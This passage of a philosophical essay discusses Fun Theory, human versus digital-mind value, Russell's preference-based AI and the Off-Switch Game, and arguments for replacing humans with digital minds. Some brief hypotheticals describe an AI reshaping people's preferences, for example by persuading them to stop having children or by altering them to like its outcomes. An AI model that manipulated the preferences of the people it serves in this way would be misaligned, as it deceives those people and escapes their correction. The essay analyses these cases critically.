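Some people may not meet the requirement even now. Hanson asked whether *In Praise of Boredom* described the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He said many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and when they want something new, such as a car, they want it as a sign of status. Another reader pointed out that some people enjoy playing Mario Kart thousands of times. A third replied that such lives probably vary more from year to year than they appear to, and that people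 would find true repetition unbearable. The third reader may well be right, but if Hanson is right, a curious alien fits Yudkowsky's standard better than a person who is content to keep winning in the same way.

### Consequences, choice and other people

Several of the laws concern people's connection to the world around them. *Sensual Experience* argues for a world that, unlike a windowless office, fully engages people's senses, bodies and brains. That world could look more like the savanna on which humans evolved, or people could acquire brains and bodies suited to other surroundings. In *Living By Your Own Strength*, Yudkowsky notes that hunter-gatherers strung their own bows and whittled their own flutes, whereas imaginary utopias tend to offer more and more buttons whose effects are harder and harder to understand. He would rather people grew stronger by using their own abilities and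 tools they understood.

*Emotional Involvement* adds that what people do should have lasting consequences, and that a series of superb video games does not make a life story. A reader objected that players can learn from games, talk about them and compete or cooperate in them, so games do have effects that last. The objection seems fair, but it supports the requirement, because the reader defends games by pointing to their lasting consequences.

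Yudkowsky values choice, but with more qualifications. In *Free to Optimize*, he wants people to plan and steer their own lives. A powerful being that improved every life individually would leave people little to plan, so he suggests stable rules that are the same for everyone. But he does not think more options are always better. In *Harmful Options*, he argues that an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse to take it. *Devil's Offers* deals with extreme temptations, such as a very addictive drug that is always available, where one lapse in a lifetime could be ruinous.

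Other people matter because minds are among the most complicated things anyone deals with, and because people respond to each other with sympathy, not merely as machines to manipulate. *Interpersonal Entanglement* therefore warns against giving everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner, which would make life simpler in the wrong way. In *Dunbar's Function*, Yudkowsky contrasts ancestral bands of about 50 people, whose members had some real influence over decisions, with the present world, where someone who compares himself with six billion others will rarely be the best at anything.

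*Higher Purpose* considers how people would find meaning if altruists succeeded. Altruists now find it in rescuing people, but few people would need rescuing in a good enough world. Its inhabitants would need to care about other things, such as their friends, the truth and shared projects.

### Whom do the requirements mention?

Yudkowsky usually writes "people" in the laws, and he uses the word for beings far from the present human form. The table lists what each requirement assumes about its beneficiaries and, separately, whether they must be human.

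| Requirement | What it assumes | Must they be human? |
|---|---|---|
| Joy in something real | Conscious experience and contact with a real world | No |
| Novelty that teaches | An ability to learn and a lasting wish to do so | No |
| Rising challenge | An individual who can grow | No, and staying human may get in the way |
| Lasting consequences | An individual with a past and a future | No |
| Choice and self-reliance | A being that can plan | No |
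| Engaged senses | A body, or something like one, that suits its surroundings | No |
| Other people | Minds that feel sympathy for each other | No |
| Small communities | Humanlike feelings about rank and influence | Only their emotions must be humanlike |

Yudkowsky comes close to stating this. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he writes that if he had to choose the most important human qualities, the top three would be sympathy, boredom and consciousness. Losing any one of them would destroy most of the expected value of the future. But if aliens had independently evolved only these three, "we might even want to be friends". Two civilisations with a similar sense of boredom could enjoy each other's art. Aliens without it might spend eternity playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had found, or turn themselves into "orgasmium", another name for hedonium.

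Some requirements do concern people already alive. A life can improve, or have lasting consequences, only if the same individual is there later. A series of brief, delighted minds, each replaced by the next, would not have lives of this kind. *Changing Emotions* goes further and urges care with the minds people already have. Yudkowsky thinks altering minds is far more difficult and ethically risky than altering bodies or surroundings. He advises looking first for a change to the environment, then preferring small changes to the mind over large ones.

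The people who now benefit from this advice are humans. In a world that also contained uploads, the same caution would apply to them. It would give little guidance on whether anyone should have children or what kind of minds should come next.

### Minor characters in the Culture

One of the laws does name humans. Yudkowsky says "human minds" should not have to compete on equal terms with vastly superior beings, and he gives the reason in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008). The essay is about the Culture, a civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. Its citizens are beautiful and healthy, can release pleasant drugs from glands in their brains, and usually live for about four hundred years before choosing to die. Artificial superintelligences called Minds run the big ships and population centres. Jacobs (2009), in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, quotes an interview in which Banks says he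 would absolutely like to live there and calls it his "secular heaven".

Yudkowsky complains that life in the Culture is neither very challenging nor very novel, and that its citizens don't get smarter as they age. His main complaint is that the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compares them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. In Yudkowsky's view, the four children who fight the White Witch are unnecessary, because Aslan defeats her and could have led the armies without them.

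To isolate the complaint, he asks readers to suppose that people could have the Culture's technology, health, wealth and freedom, and could also look forward to growing in intelligence themselves. He then asks whether they would still want new superintelligences nearby or would prefer a world without them. He imagines a reader objecting that nobody could have the rest of the Culture without the Minds. He answers that the reader is then calling the Minds a necessary evil, and so has already conceded that people would do without them if they could.

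The Culture justifies its easy life by the good it does for less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky thinks this cannot work. If the Minds could do this work faster and better themselves, it does not justify the human lives, and anyone who hands out small roles "to supply meaning" is only pretending to need help. In his view, either the citizens' lives are good enough to need no further justification, or they need to change.

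Yudkowsky says he does not want to keep biological humans in charge forever. He expects existing people to grow into Minds at a pace that is good for them, and he allows that people created later might be Minds from the start. New human-level people might also have different emotions, so that the presence of greater minds would not trouble them.

That last possibility shows that the harm comes from combining inferior ability with a desire to matter, and neither requires being human. Aliens with the same desire would have the same complaint against the Minds, and humans engineered to lack it would have none. The superior being doesn't have to be artificial either. When a reader called Zubon asked what would happen if one human became a Mind well ahead of everyone else, Yudkowsky suggested that whoever ran such a world could fence off people who grew too quickly, or slow down their subjective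 time.

The complaint therefore applies to any being overshadowed in this way. It is less clear how much weight it deserves. One reader said he would not be the main character anyway and only wanted the story to continue. Others pointed out that people still play chess even though computers beat them. In one of Banks's later novels, as a reader recalls, a nonhuman composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says it could, but compares his work to climbing a mountain that one could also reach by helicopter. That seems a good answer for many activities, but it is less convincing for people who want to help decide what happens to the galaxy, because their contribution would be useful only if nobody else could make a better one.

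The essay also makes a different argument, which does favour people now alive. Yudkowsky imagines a critic who accuses him of caring too much about "six billion squishy things" given the vastness of space and time. He replies that there was enough sacrifice in the past and that he wants the future to go on as it begins, "with concern for the living". He thinks casually trampling on six billion people would be a bad start. He also refuses to decide on his own authority that humanity has handed the future to its successors. This is one reason he wants the first superintelligence to have no conscious experience. He thinks creating a new kind of sentient mind is a huge, irreversible step, so people now alive should have the chance to consider it first.

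Combined with the caution about altering minds, this gives existing people a fair amount of protection. They already have the emotions that make being overshadowed hurt, and rebuilding those emotions is riskier than changing their surroundings, so the powerful should adapt the world to them. Newly created minds could have different emotions from the start. Still, existing people get this treatment because they are alive and would mind being overshadowed. Yudkowsky says only that they might prefer to remain the main characters "for now". If they all chose to become Minds, nobody would be left in human form, and he would not object.

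### Could competition eliminate the fun?

In Yudkowsky's essay the danger comes from superior beings with good intentions. Bostrom, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), considers a future that nobody directs. He asks whether "eudaimonic" agents, who spend some of their time and resources on the things that make life worth living, could hold their own against agents who don't. The argument runs roughly as follows:

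1. Humans enjoy many costly activities, such as art, humour, dancing and sport. These may have evolved partly as displays that advertise a person's qualities to mates and allies.
2. Future agents may have cheaper ways to prove their qualities. A mind that runs on a computer could, for example, let an auditor inspect it.
3. The displays would then bring no competitive advantage, and an agent that worked all the time would have more to invest in growth.
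4. Uploads can reproduce by copying themselves, so an agent with more resources can quickly have more copies.
5. If this competition continues without control, agents that never stop working will replace the eudaimonic ones.

A small difference in growth rates is enough to make eudaimonic agents rare, even if no one attacks or exploits them. Suppose their numbers grow by 9% a year and those of pure workers by 10%, and only one agent in a thousand is a pure worker at first. Fewer than a tenth of the agents will be eudaimonic after a thousand years, and about one in 86,000 after two thousand.

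Bostrom also describes a worse scenario, in which consciousness disappears. Uploaded minds find it efficient to outsource one mental function after another to specialised modules. Eventually the modules run a complex economy that might look highly advanced from the outside, but no person is left to benefit from it.

The weak point is the claim that fun is useless in competition. Play and curiosity may help agents find new ideas, in which case some of the fun would survive. Bostrom argues that nobody has good reason to rely on this. Individual agents can't solve the problem by choosing to enjoy themselves, because they would fall behind. He therefore thinks that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government. It could change which ways of life succeed, for instance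 by taxing agents that contribute only to growth and supporting eudaimonic ones.

The line of descent from humans could be unbroken, as with the parents who redesign their children for a million years. Bostrom's singleton would protect a way of life, supporting playful machines as readily as playful humans and giving little help to a human who did nothing but work.

### A world with no problems left

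In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes instead that humanity has avoided such disasters and solved its practical problems. Machines can do every useful task better than people can, so people lose their jobs, and many leisure activities become pointless too. There is no reason to go to the gym if a pill produces the same fitness, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into the brain.

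As the Astral Codex Ten *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* explains, technology that advanced could remove boredom and the feeling that life has no meaning, which are the obvious worries about such a future. People could have overwhelming experiences of meaning whenever they liked. The remaining worry is that these feelings would be unwarranted and that producing them directly would be cheating, which is the problem of Stock's pill applied to a whole life.

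Bostrom responds by building up a list of goods, starting with pleasure, which he takes very seriously. He then adds the "texture" of experience, so that people's pleasure can consist in appreciating beauty or understanding something profound. He also adds activities done for their own sake, and artificial purposes like those in a game, where a player adopts a goal to make the activity possible. Finally, he adds purposes that come from traditions and relationships. For example, if a friend wants you to make something for her yourself, having a machine make a better one would not give her what she wanted.

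That last kind of purpose gives particular people something to do that no one else could do in their place. They need not be human, since two uploads could have the same sort of friendship. Bostrom is also more willing than Yudkowsky to accept games as part of a good life. Yudkowsky wants consequences that run through a whole life, but a world with no problems left may have few serious consequences. People would then have to find them in what they mean to each other, or create them by agreement.

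Hedonium would have the first of Bostrom's goods in abundance and none of the others, at least if its minds were as simple as possible. That objection is milder than calling hedonium worthless. On this view, a universe of bliss could be very good and still be worse than one in which blissful beings also had something to appreciate, something to do and someone to do it with.

### Galaxies full of tiny brains

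Soares and Yudkowsky discuss a universe of this kind in *Losing the Future*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book. The empty galaxies they expect from a hastily built superintelligence would be even worse. They guess that consciousness isn't necessary for efficient thinking, just as Deep Blue didn't need pleasure or pain to win at chess. In that case, consciousness will be common in the distant future only if something wants it to be. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still.

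They then suppose that it does care about happiness. It might fill the galaxies with almost endless copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each feeling as much as possible forever. They say this would probably be "an incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the more complex, diverse and happy future that could have existed. An outcome can be a tragedy in this sense and still be better than an empty universe. The tiny brains lack full lives, variety and other people to care about, which are all familiar themes from Fun Theory.

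Soares and Yudkowsky hope for galaxies "full of entities who care about one another, having fun", but they do not say that these entities must include humans. They don't much mind whether "humans or our descendants or our creations" have two eyes or five a billion years from now. Their hope would be fulfilled even if the galaxies belonged entirely to kind and curious machines that enjoyed each other's company, though they separately object to the killing of everyone now alive.

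## Do humans set the standard of value, or are they among the things it values?

Soares and Yudkowsky would call a galaxy of kind and curious machines a success, judging it by human values. This is consistent because humans can matter to a theory of value in two separate ways. They can be specifiers of value, meaning that their minds fix the standard for judging outcomes, and they can be bearers of value, meaning that their existence or their lives count as good by that standard.

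Humans could set the standard for what is valuable without being among the valuable things, just as a metal bar near Paris defined the length of the metre until 1960. The bar determined what it meant for a road to be a thousand metres long, but no road had to contain the bar, and melting it down would not have shortened any road.

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay on Read the Sequences mostly discusses humans as the ones who specify what is valuable. He says people give up old moral rules only because they hold some higher rule that favours the change. Anyone who wants to improve on present human morality therefore needs a criterion of improvement, which he writes would be "physically represented in our brains, and our brains alone". He adds that valuable things come about only because something that values them acts, but a machine that shared human values could do that.

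### The distinction in symbols

We can write the standard as

V = E(H)

where H is the state of human minds at some moment, such as today. It includes what people want, believe and feel, and also how they would like to change. E is a process of reflection that starts from those minds and works out what they would endorse with more knowledge and thought. V is the result, a ranking of whole histories of the world from the first moment to the last. How E would work is a hard problem, but the distinction needs only its input and its output.

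Humans are specifiers if V, the ranking of histories by value, depends on H, the state of human minds, so that some other state H′ would have led to a different ranking. They are bearers if V ranks a history higher because of the human lives in it. Even then, V protects humans only if it ranks a history with humans above one in which equally good substitutes replace them.

Suppose reflection on H leads to a simple standard. Each life gets three scores between 0 and 1, one each for discovery, friendship and novelty. The value of a life is the product of its scores, and the value of a history is the sum of the values of all the lives in it. In one possible history, ten billion humans live on. In another, the last humans die peacefully of old age and ten billion conscious machines follow them.

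| | Human world | Machine world |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each of the three goods | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Value of one life | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Value of ten billion lives | 5.12 billion | 7.29 billion |

Human minds supplied the whole standard, and each human life has value under it, but V still ranks the machine world higher. Suppose that people had slightly different minds, H′, and that after reflection they would also give a bonus of 3 billion to any history in which humans continue. The human world would then score 8.12 billion and rank above the machine world, as it would with any bonus above 2.17 billion. The equation V = E(H) holds in both cases, but whether the ranking favours humans depends on what human minds contain and what survives reflection.

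When H is measured matters, because if V always followed the minds that existed at the time, an AI could make any future score well by altering people until they liked it. Yudkowsky's talk of inheritance suggests a standard that starts from human minds as they are and changes only in ways those minds would approve. Such a standard can still apply after those minds are gone.

One reader of the essay disagreed. He said that if humans died out and intelligent octopuses developed art, music and science, that future would contain nothing of value because no humans would be around to value it. Another reader replied by imagining a switch that decides whether, after human extinction, the octopus civilisation arises or nothing does. He would choose the octopuses, and would even pay something to ensure this. I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, since people who write wills already care about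 a world they will not see. But the first reader could still say that his own values, on reflection, give the octopuses no weight, in which case the two disagree about what H contains.

Being a specifier gives humans some protection for a time. An AI whose goal is to act on V, but that does not yet know what V is, has a reason to preserve the evidence of what V is, and living people are the best evidence. This reason is purely instrumental and would no longer apply once the AI had worked out what V is or had stored detailed enough records of human brains.

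### Cosmopolitan values come from somewhere

In 2022, Soares responded to the complaint that judging the whole universe by human values is parochial. He wants a standard that cares about minds of every kind, including alien and artificial ones, which he calls cosmopolitan. But he points out that a cosmopolitan still cares what happens. She should be happier to hear that a weird, friendly, conscious species will settle a galaxy than that a paperclip maximizer will. Her standard therefore has definite content, which Soares thinks exists in human brains, and perhaps in some alien ones, but not in the stars. If explorers found a pile of sand that happened to spell out a different standard in Morse code, they would have no reason to adopt it.

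He compares the cosmopolitan to a citizen who sincerely prefers non-nationalism. She is a citizen of one country, but her preference concerns people everywhere. In the same way, someone can judge the universe by human values without caring only about humans.

Soares tests the idea on imaginary ant-people who would like to murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses, and who trade peacefully only because humans can defend themselves. He would be fair and kind to them anyway. If the ant-people were about to wipe out a weaker species, the Fuzzies, he would want humans to bargain for the Fuzzies' safety, and he would not weaken his compassion as a compromise with the ant-people. The standard therefore protects the Fuzzies even though they had no part in setting it.

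This protects humans less than one might expect. Soares says that in the long run people should improve their brains dramatically, "or even replace ourselves with an entirely new sort of mind". He cares a great deal which sort, but he would choose it by the standard that human brains now contain, and the best mind by that standard might not be human. He also doubts that humans who could reach three times as many stars as the ant-people should hand over a third of them to make the shares equal, since he expects human values to produce more of what cosmopolitans care about. That is a reason to give the stars to whoever holds human values, whether or not they are human. He does suggest that cosmopolitan values would mean reserving a fair share of the universe for kinds of fun that began with humans, but these could continue without humans, just as chess has outlived its inventors.

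The comparison with the citizen implies more protection for humans than Soares's remark about replacement does. A citizen who rejects nationalism thinks that her compatriots count as much as foreigners do. She might welcome her country's merger with its neighbours, but she would expect all the inhabitants to survive it. If humans are like her compatriots, cosmopolitanism gives no special weight to the species, but each living human remains a moral patient. This doesn't answer the replacement argument, in which everyone also counts equally.

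Some philosophers will reject the claim that human brains set the standard of value. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, human minds detect value roughly as thermometers detect heat. Humans would then not set the standard, but they would be no safer, because the machine world might also be the better one according to those facts.

### Aliens who inherited nothing

The Fuzzies also raise a difficulty for Yudkowsky's claim that a worthwhile future has to inherit human morals, since creatures who never met a human seem to matter a good deal. Yudkowsky's own science-fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) contains an even sharper example. He wrote it partly to illustrate "naturalistic metaethics", an account of what morality is that appeals only to the natural world.

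In the story, a human spaceship meets aliens made of crystal who eat nearly all their own children. Their ancestors had far more offspring than they could feed, and tribes that thinned them out did better, so the aliens evolved to hold the practice sacred. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children can talk, and they run away and scream. Their brains are so hard that they probably suffer for about a month after the parent swallows them. Yet the adults love their children, have honour and friendship, write literature, and have lived in peace for centuries. They send the humans a long, careful argument for eating babies, based partly on the claim that it speeds up evolution, which they think any species should accept as a reason.

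None of the humans is persuaded, and they do not expect to persuade the aliens. But several of the crew want to go to war to save the alien children. When one officer starts to say that human standards do not apply, another slaps him and asks whether it would be right for the aliens to eat human children just because they wanted to. The crew clearly treat the alien children as moral patients, though neither the children nor their parents inherited anything from human morals.

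A reader of the 2009 essay said that the story contradicts it. Another replied that fiction is not evidence, and that the aliens only stand for human differences of opinion. The first reader was happy to drop the story because he had a real example of the same problem. He values an octopus's life less than a human's but more than a paperclip. Natural selection seems likely to repeatedly produce animals that feel pleasure and pain, so he saw no reason why a world shaped by their goals should be worth almost nothing. He argued that anyone who disagrees must also say which of our own ancestors mattered, including whether *Homo erectus* did if chimpanzees don't.

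The best reply for Yudkowsky is that a being can matter a great deal even if the future it designs is bad. The alien children matter by the crew's standard, which is why the crew are horrified by a civilisation that eats them. If the aliens filled the galaxy, their children's suffering could make it worse than an empty one. Caring about someone's welfare is different from wanting that person's goals to shape the future, as parents of small children see every day. The crew's concern also has a clear source, since they inherited human morals and the alien children matter by those morals.

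I think this reply removes the contradiction between the story and the idea of a human standard, but it doesn't fully defend the original claim. Yudkowsky expected a future without the inheritance to be dull and not worth mourning. The crystal aliens' civilisation is terrible but not dull, and if they could give up eating children, most people would be sorry to see their literature and friendships vanish. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that minds whose values come neither from humans nor from a history much like humanity's will almost certainly produce a worthless future. Soares seems to hold a similar view, since he expects evolved aliens to share more with humans than a carelessly built AI would.

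The modest version, however, is worse for humans than the original, which at least made humanity a necessary ancestor of any good future. If aliens can develop friendship and curiosity on their own, a good future still needs values that rate well by the human standard, but those values don't have to come from humans.

The Super Happy People, a third species in *Three Worlds Collide*, are far more advanced than humans. They love humans and want them to be happy, and they want to abolish suffering by fundamentally altering human minds. They count human lives as good or bad, so humans are bearers of value under their standard. But the humans have no say in the change, which is a large part of what makes the offer frightening.

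### The holder of claims

Humans might therefore have a third role, as holders of claims. A holder of claims is a being whose preferences count because they are its own. For example, a competent adult can refuse an operation even though her doctor may know what would be best for her health and care deeply about it. Her refusal does not redefine health, so she is not acting as a specifier. It also counts even if the operation would have made her life go better, so she is more than a bearer of welfare.

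Under V = E(H), people's preferences are used to construct a standard of value. After that, a person's wish to go on living has only the weight the standard gives it, which might be none. A theory that treats people as holders of claims still counts the wish as that person's claim.

The best-known proposal of this kind in AI is in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. His slides for the Future of Life Institute (2019) give three principles. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. In an earlier version for Scientific American, he had written "human values". In a passage of the book quoted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that "values" made people think he wanted to install a moral code of his own, whereas he meant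 anything that a person wants, "from pizza to paradise". For each person on Earth, his machine would learn a separate model of which life that person would prefer. According to the forum post *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, these are preferences between entire lives, like those you would have if you could try out two versions of your own.

Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about the true objective will be easier to control and more deferential. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows why, using a model in which a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a human who knows her own preferences will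 allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting has the highest expected value, 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

### Does satisfying preferences protect humans better?

In the standard version of Russell's model, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes it, one human and one robot share a single utility function, which only the human knows. For many people, Russell suggests to Gardels, one could consider a simple machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities:

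W = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

Here N is the number of humans now alive, and each u measures how much one of them prefers a given history. Suppose N is ten billion, and a person's u is 1 if she lives out her life and 0 if someone kills her. Killing everyone to make room for the machine world lowers W from ten billion to zero. However wonderful the machines' lives might be, they add nothing to the sum unless some human wants the machines to exist. The AI that does the calculating has no stake of its own either. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that his machines need no rule like Isaac Asimov's third law, which tells robots to preserve themselves. They would stay in working order only for the sake of the people who need them.

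W protects people now alive more firmly than V does. Under V, enough excellent digital lives could outweigh ten billion deaths unless reflection happened to produce a reason against it. Under W, the digital lives would carry no weight against those deaths.

The species gets much less protection. Suppose people stop having children but nobody dies early, and half of them wanted humanity to continue enough that their u falls from 1 to 0.9. W then falls to 9.5 billion. A machine that maximised W would try to avoid this unless allowing it brought the same people benefits worth more than half a billion in total. If an AI first persuaded everyone that having children was wrong, as in Torres's example, W would not fall at all.

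That example also shows why it matters where preferences come from. If a machine can influence what people want, changing their wants may be easier than satisfying them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that maximising preferences is an ill-posed goal when estimates of those preferences are uncertain, conflicting or unstable. In such cases it recommends keeping people's future options open, including their ability to form new beliefs and preferences. The proposal would count against talking humanity into extinction, since that would leave people no future options.

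Addition also lets many small claims outweigh one person's claim. If the death of an unpopular man pleased each of the other ten billion people by slightly more than one ten-billionth of a unit, W would go up. Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* discusses preferences of this kind, such as sadism and envy, and asks whether machines should simply ignore them. It also recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being with such enormous joys and miseries that it would take a grossly unequal share of everything. Russell told Gardels that a person's right to life beats someone else's religious belief that requires killing him, "every time". Most people will agree, but that result comes from a right that limits what the sum may do, not from the sum itself. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly argues that machines that follow people's informed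 preferences may need further limits on what they do.

Russell's uncertainty principle gives the machine a continuing reason to listen to people. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as saying that the machine "will never achieve complete certainty". But the same work also quotes him as observing that abundant written and filmed evidence already exists of what humans do and how other humans react. A machine could keep learning about human preferences from this archive after humans were gone. So the reason not to kill them has to come from Russell's first principle, which makes their preferences the machine's goal as well as something it studies.

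The difference between W and V also narrows as the machine gets better at interpretation. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so the machine has to estimate what they really want instead of taking their behaviour at face value, perhaps by asking what they would want if they were rational and informed. With enough correction, each u becomes the output of a small process of reflection on one person's mind. A woman who says she wants to live might then be told that her corrected preferences favour making way for something better. Her claim protects her only if the machine has to take her actual refusal seriously, as the surgeon does.

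Reflection on human values could lead to a standard that includes such claims. Most people think that nobody may kill them for the sake of a better replacement, and if this conviction survived E, V would contain it. Russell's design builds the claims in from the beginning, so humans do not have to wait for the result of that reflection. The word "human" in his first principle gives them this extra security, but it leaves every other mind dependent on human goodwill. If digital minds turn out to be moral patients with wishes of their own, this arrangement will be hard to justify to them.

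## Could digital beings optimised for complex value replace humans?

If machines weighed the interests of digital minds as well as those of humans, the replacement argument would return. People who think value is complex can reject its hedonistic form, but the argument also works without hedonism:

1. The value of a life depends on many goods, such as joy, discovery, novelty and choice, and a lot of one cannot make up for having none of another.
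2. Digital minds could have all of these goods.
3. They could have them more fully than humans do, or at a lower cost in resources.
4. All that matters is how much value lives contain in total, regardless of who lives them.
5. Resources are limited, so whatever sustains humans is unavailable to digital minds.

Therefore replacing humans with well-designed digital minds would make the world better.

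The complexity view supplies the first premise and is consistent with the others. Whether digital minds could have all these goods, and how many resources that would take, is a question about machines rather than about what is valuable, and physics limits the resources available. People who think value is complex can accept or reject the remaining premise, that only the total matters.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, reaches a similar conclusion about the utilitarian Peter Singer. Singer once hoped to show that persons are irreplaceable by measuring welfare in satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. McMahan argues that the choice of measure makes no difference to replaceability, which depends on whether a theory gives people a reason to add well-being to the world by creating new individuals. If it does, new individuals can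 in principle make up for the loss of old ones. McMahan is comparing pleasure with preferences, but his point applies equally to a long list of goods, which would make a good replacement harder to build without making replacement wrong.

Someone could block the argument by counting only effects on individuals who already exist or will exist whatever anyone does. Nobody would then have a reason to create digital minds for their own sake. But McMahan points out that, apart from effects on others, nobody would have a reason to avoid creating a person whose whole life would be miserable. Shulman and Bostrom add that a strict version gives people no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. The view would also stop helping humans once digital minds existed, because the welfare of those minds would then count too.

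Fragility gives a practical reason for caution, because anyone who designs a replacement for humans has to decide what friendship consists of and could leave out something essential. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers might reduce friendship to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, then reassemble these in the most efficient form. Arbital's dialogue about friendship gives people who believe value is complex a reason to be suspicious of this approach. But the risk of leaving something out is only a reason to design carefully, or to start from uploads, which would copy a human mind without anyone having to list its contents.

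### Three ways to spend the same resources

Suppose a society has a million units of resources and can support one of three populations. A human life uses 100 units, a hedonium mind uses 1, and a member of a eudaimonic population of digital minds, who do well on many goods at once, uses 10. As with the human and machine worlds, the value of a life is the product of its scores, now for four goods, and the value of a population is the sum of the values of its lives. The resource figures and scores are all invented.

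| | Humans | Hedonium | Eudaimonic digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Joy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Discovery | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Novelty | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Choice | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Value of one life | 0.126 | 0.000001 | 0.6561 |
| Total value | 1,260 | 1 | 65,610 |
| Total joy, ignoring the other goods | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 90,000 |

If only joy counted, hedonium would score 200 times as high as humans. If the four goods are multiplied together instead, a million blissful minds are worth about as much as eight humans. But on this same measure, the eudaimonic population scores 52 times as high as the human one, because multiplication favours lives that do well on every good, and by assumption the digital lives do better than human lives on all four.

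The digital lives are about five times as good as human lives and use a tenth of the resources, and either advantage alone would be enough. If they were no better than human lives, their total would still be 12,600. If they used as many resources as human lives, it would be 6,561.

If digital minds need few enough resources, their numbers can even outweigh their lower quality of life. Digital minds that scored only 0.34 on each good would be worse off than humans in every respect, yet 100,000 of them would have a total value of 1,336, slightly more than the human total. Hedonium would also overtake humans if its minds scored 0.11 instead of 0.01 on discovery, novelty and choice. Many people will see these results as a reason not to simply add up the value of lives.

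One alternative is a "critical-level" view, which *No Easy Eutopia* lists among the standard options in population ethics. It subtracts a threshold from the value of each life, so lives below the threshold lower the total. With a threshold of 0.1, the human total falls to 260. The digital minds that scored 0.34 would make the world worse, with a total of about −8,700, and hedonium would be far worse. The eudaimonic population would score 55,610, which is 214 times the human total instead of 52 times. So a critical-level view can rule out replacing humans with many poor lives, but it strengthens the case for replacing them with excellent ones.

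### Could digital minds really do so much better?

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare from resources than humans do. They call a being that is superhumanly good at this a super-beneficiary. Some of the nine would not persuade anyone who thinks value is complex. For example, if welfare were simply the satisfaction of preferences, engineers could build minds whose only desire was for there to be at least fourteen stars, or for someone to press a certain red button at least once. Such minds would take very few resources to satisfy, but their lives would contain little discovery or friendship.

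Some advantages of digital minds apply under almost any theory of welfare. Digital minds would need no housing or transport, and they would not suffer from disease or ageing. They could also be larger or smaller than human minds. If minds' welfare grows more slowly than the resources they need as they get larger, many tiny minds will yield the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones will. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best size were exactly the human one. Even if it were, the human brain might not be the most efficient design. Much of the cortex processes detailed visual information, but people who are blind seem to be just as aware as people who can see, and they matter just as much.

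Shulman and Bostrom also consider goods that are valuable no matter what the person who has them thinks or feels. A digital mind could start life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what was right, whereas every human adult has done wrong at some point. They also borrow the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas's account of achievement, in which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A digital mind whose attention never drifted could carry out far more elaborate plans than a human. If a good life instead means fulfilling one's own nature, Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could at least equal humans, but find it less clear what doing vastly better would mean.

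The EA Forum commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list mixes two kinds of advantage. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual that turns resources into its own well-being better than any human does. But fast copying, the first item on their list, shows only that digital minds could be numerous. The distinction matters to people who refuse to add up lives, because they can ignore the size of the digital population in the table but still have to accept that each digital life is about five times as good as a human one.

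### Shiller's defence of replacement

Shiller proposes a gradual, voluntary human extinction, a conclusion that many readers would take as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. His plan does not depend on hedonism. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so they could fall in love, write novels full of self-doubt and see the beauty of a theorem. He also assumes that designers could leave out human failings such as cruelty and physical decline.

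Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, says that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who comes to exist. He supports it with the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to heat the planet for a small gain today. Yet a different climate policy would lead different people to meet and have children, so the people who suffer most from the heat would not have existed without the decision that caused it. If their lives are worth living, the decision has not made them worse off. Shiller concludes that the decision must be wrong because it leads to lower well-being when higher well-being was available. The same objection applies to choosing human children over artificial children who would have much better lives.

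He also argues that a rule counting only harms to the future would forbid too much, because nearly every major policy has both good and bad effects on later generations. People therefore need some way for the good to make up for the bad.

The comparison is strongest when the number of future lives stays the same. McMahan criticises Singer for using a similar argument, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, to justify killing one animal and creating another. In Parfit's cases, the same number of individuals exist whatever anyone chooses, whereas killing and replacing an animal creates an individual who would otherwise have had no counterpart. Shiller's plan avoids this difficulty if each artificial child takes the place of a human child who has not yet been conceived. He would need a further argument to show that a larger artificial population was better than a smaller human one.

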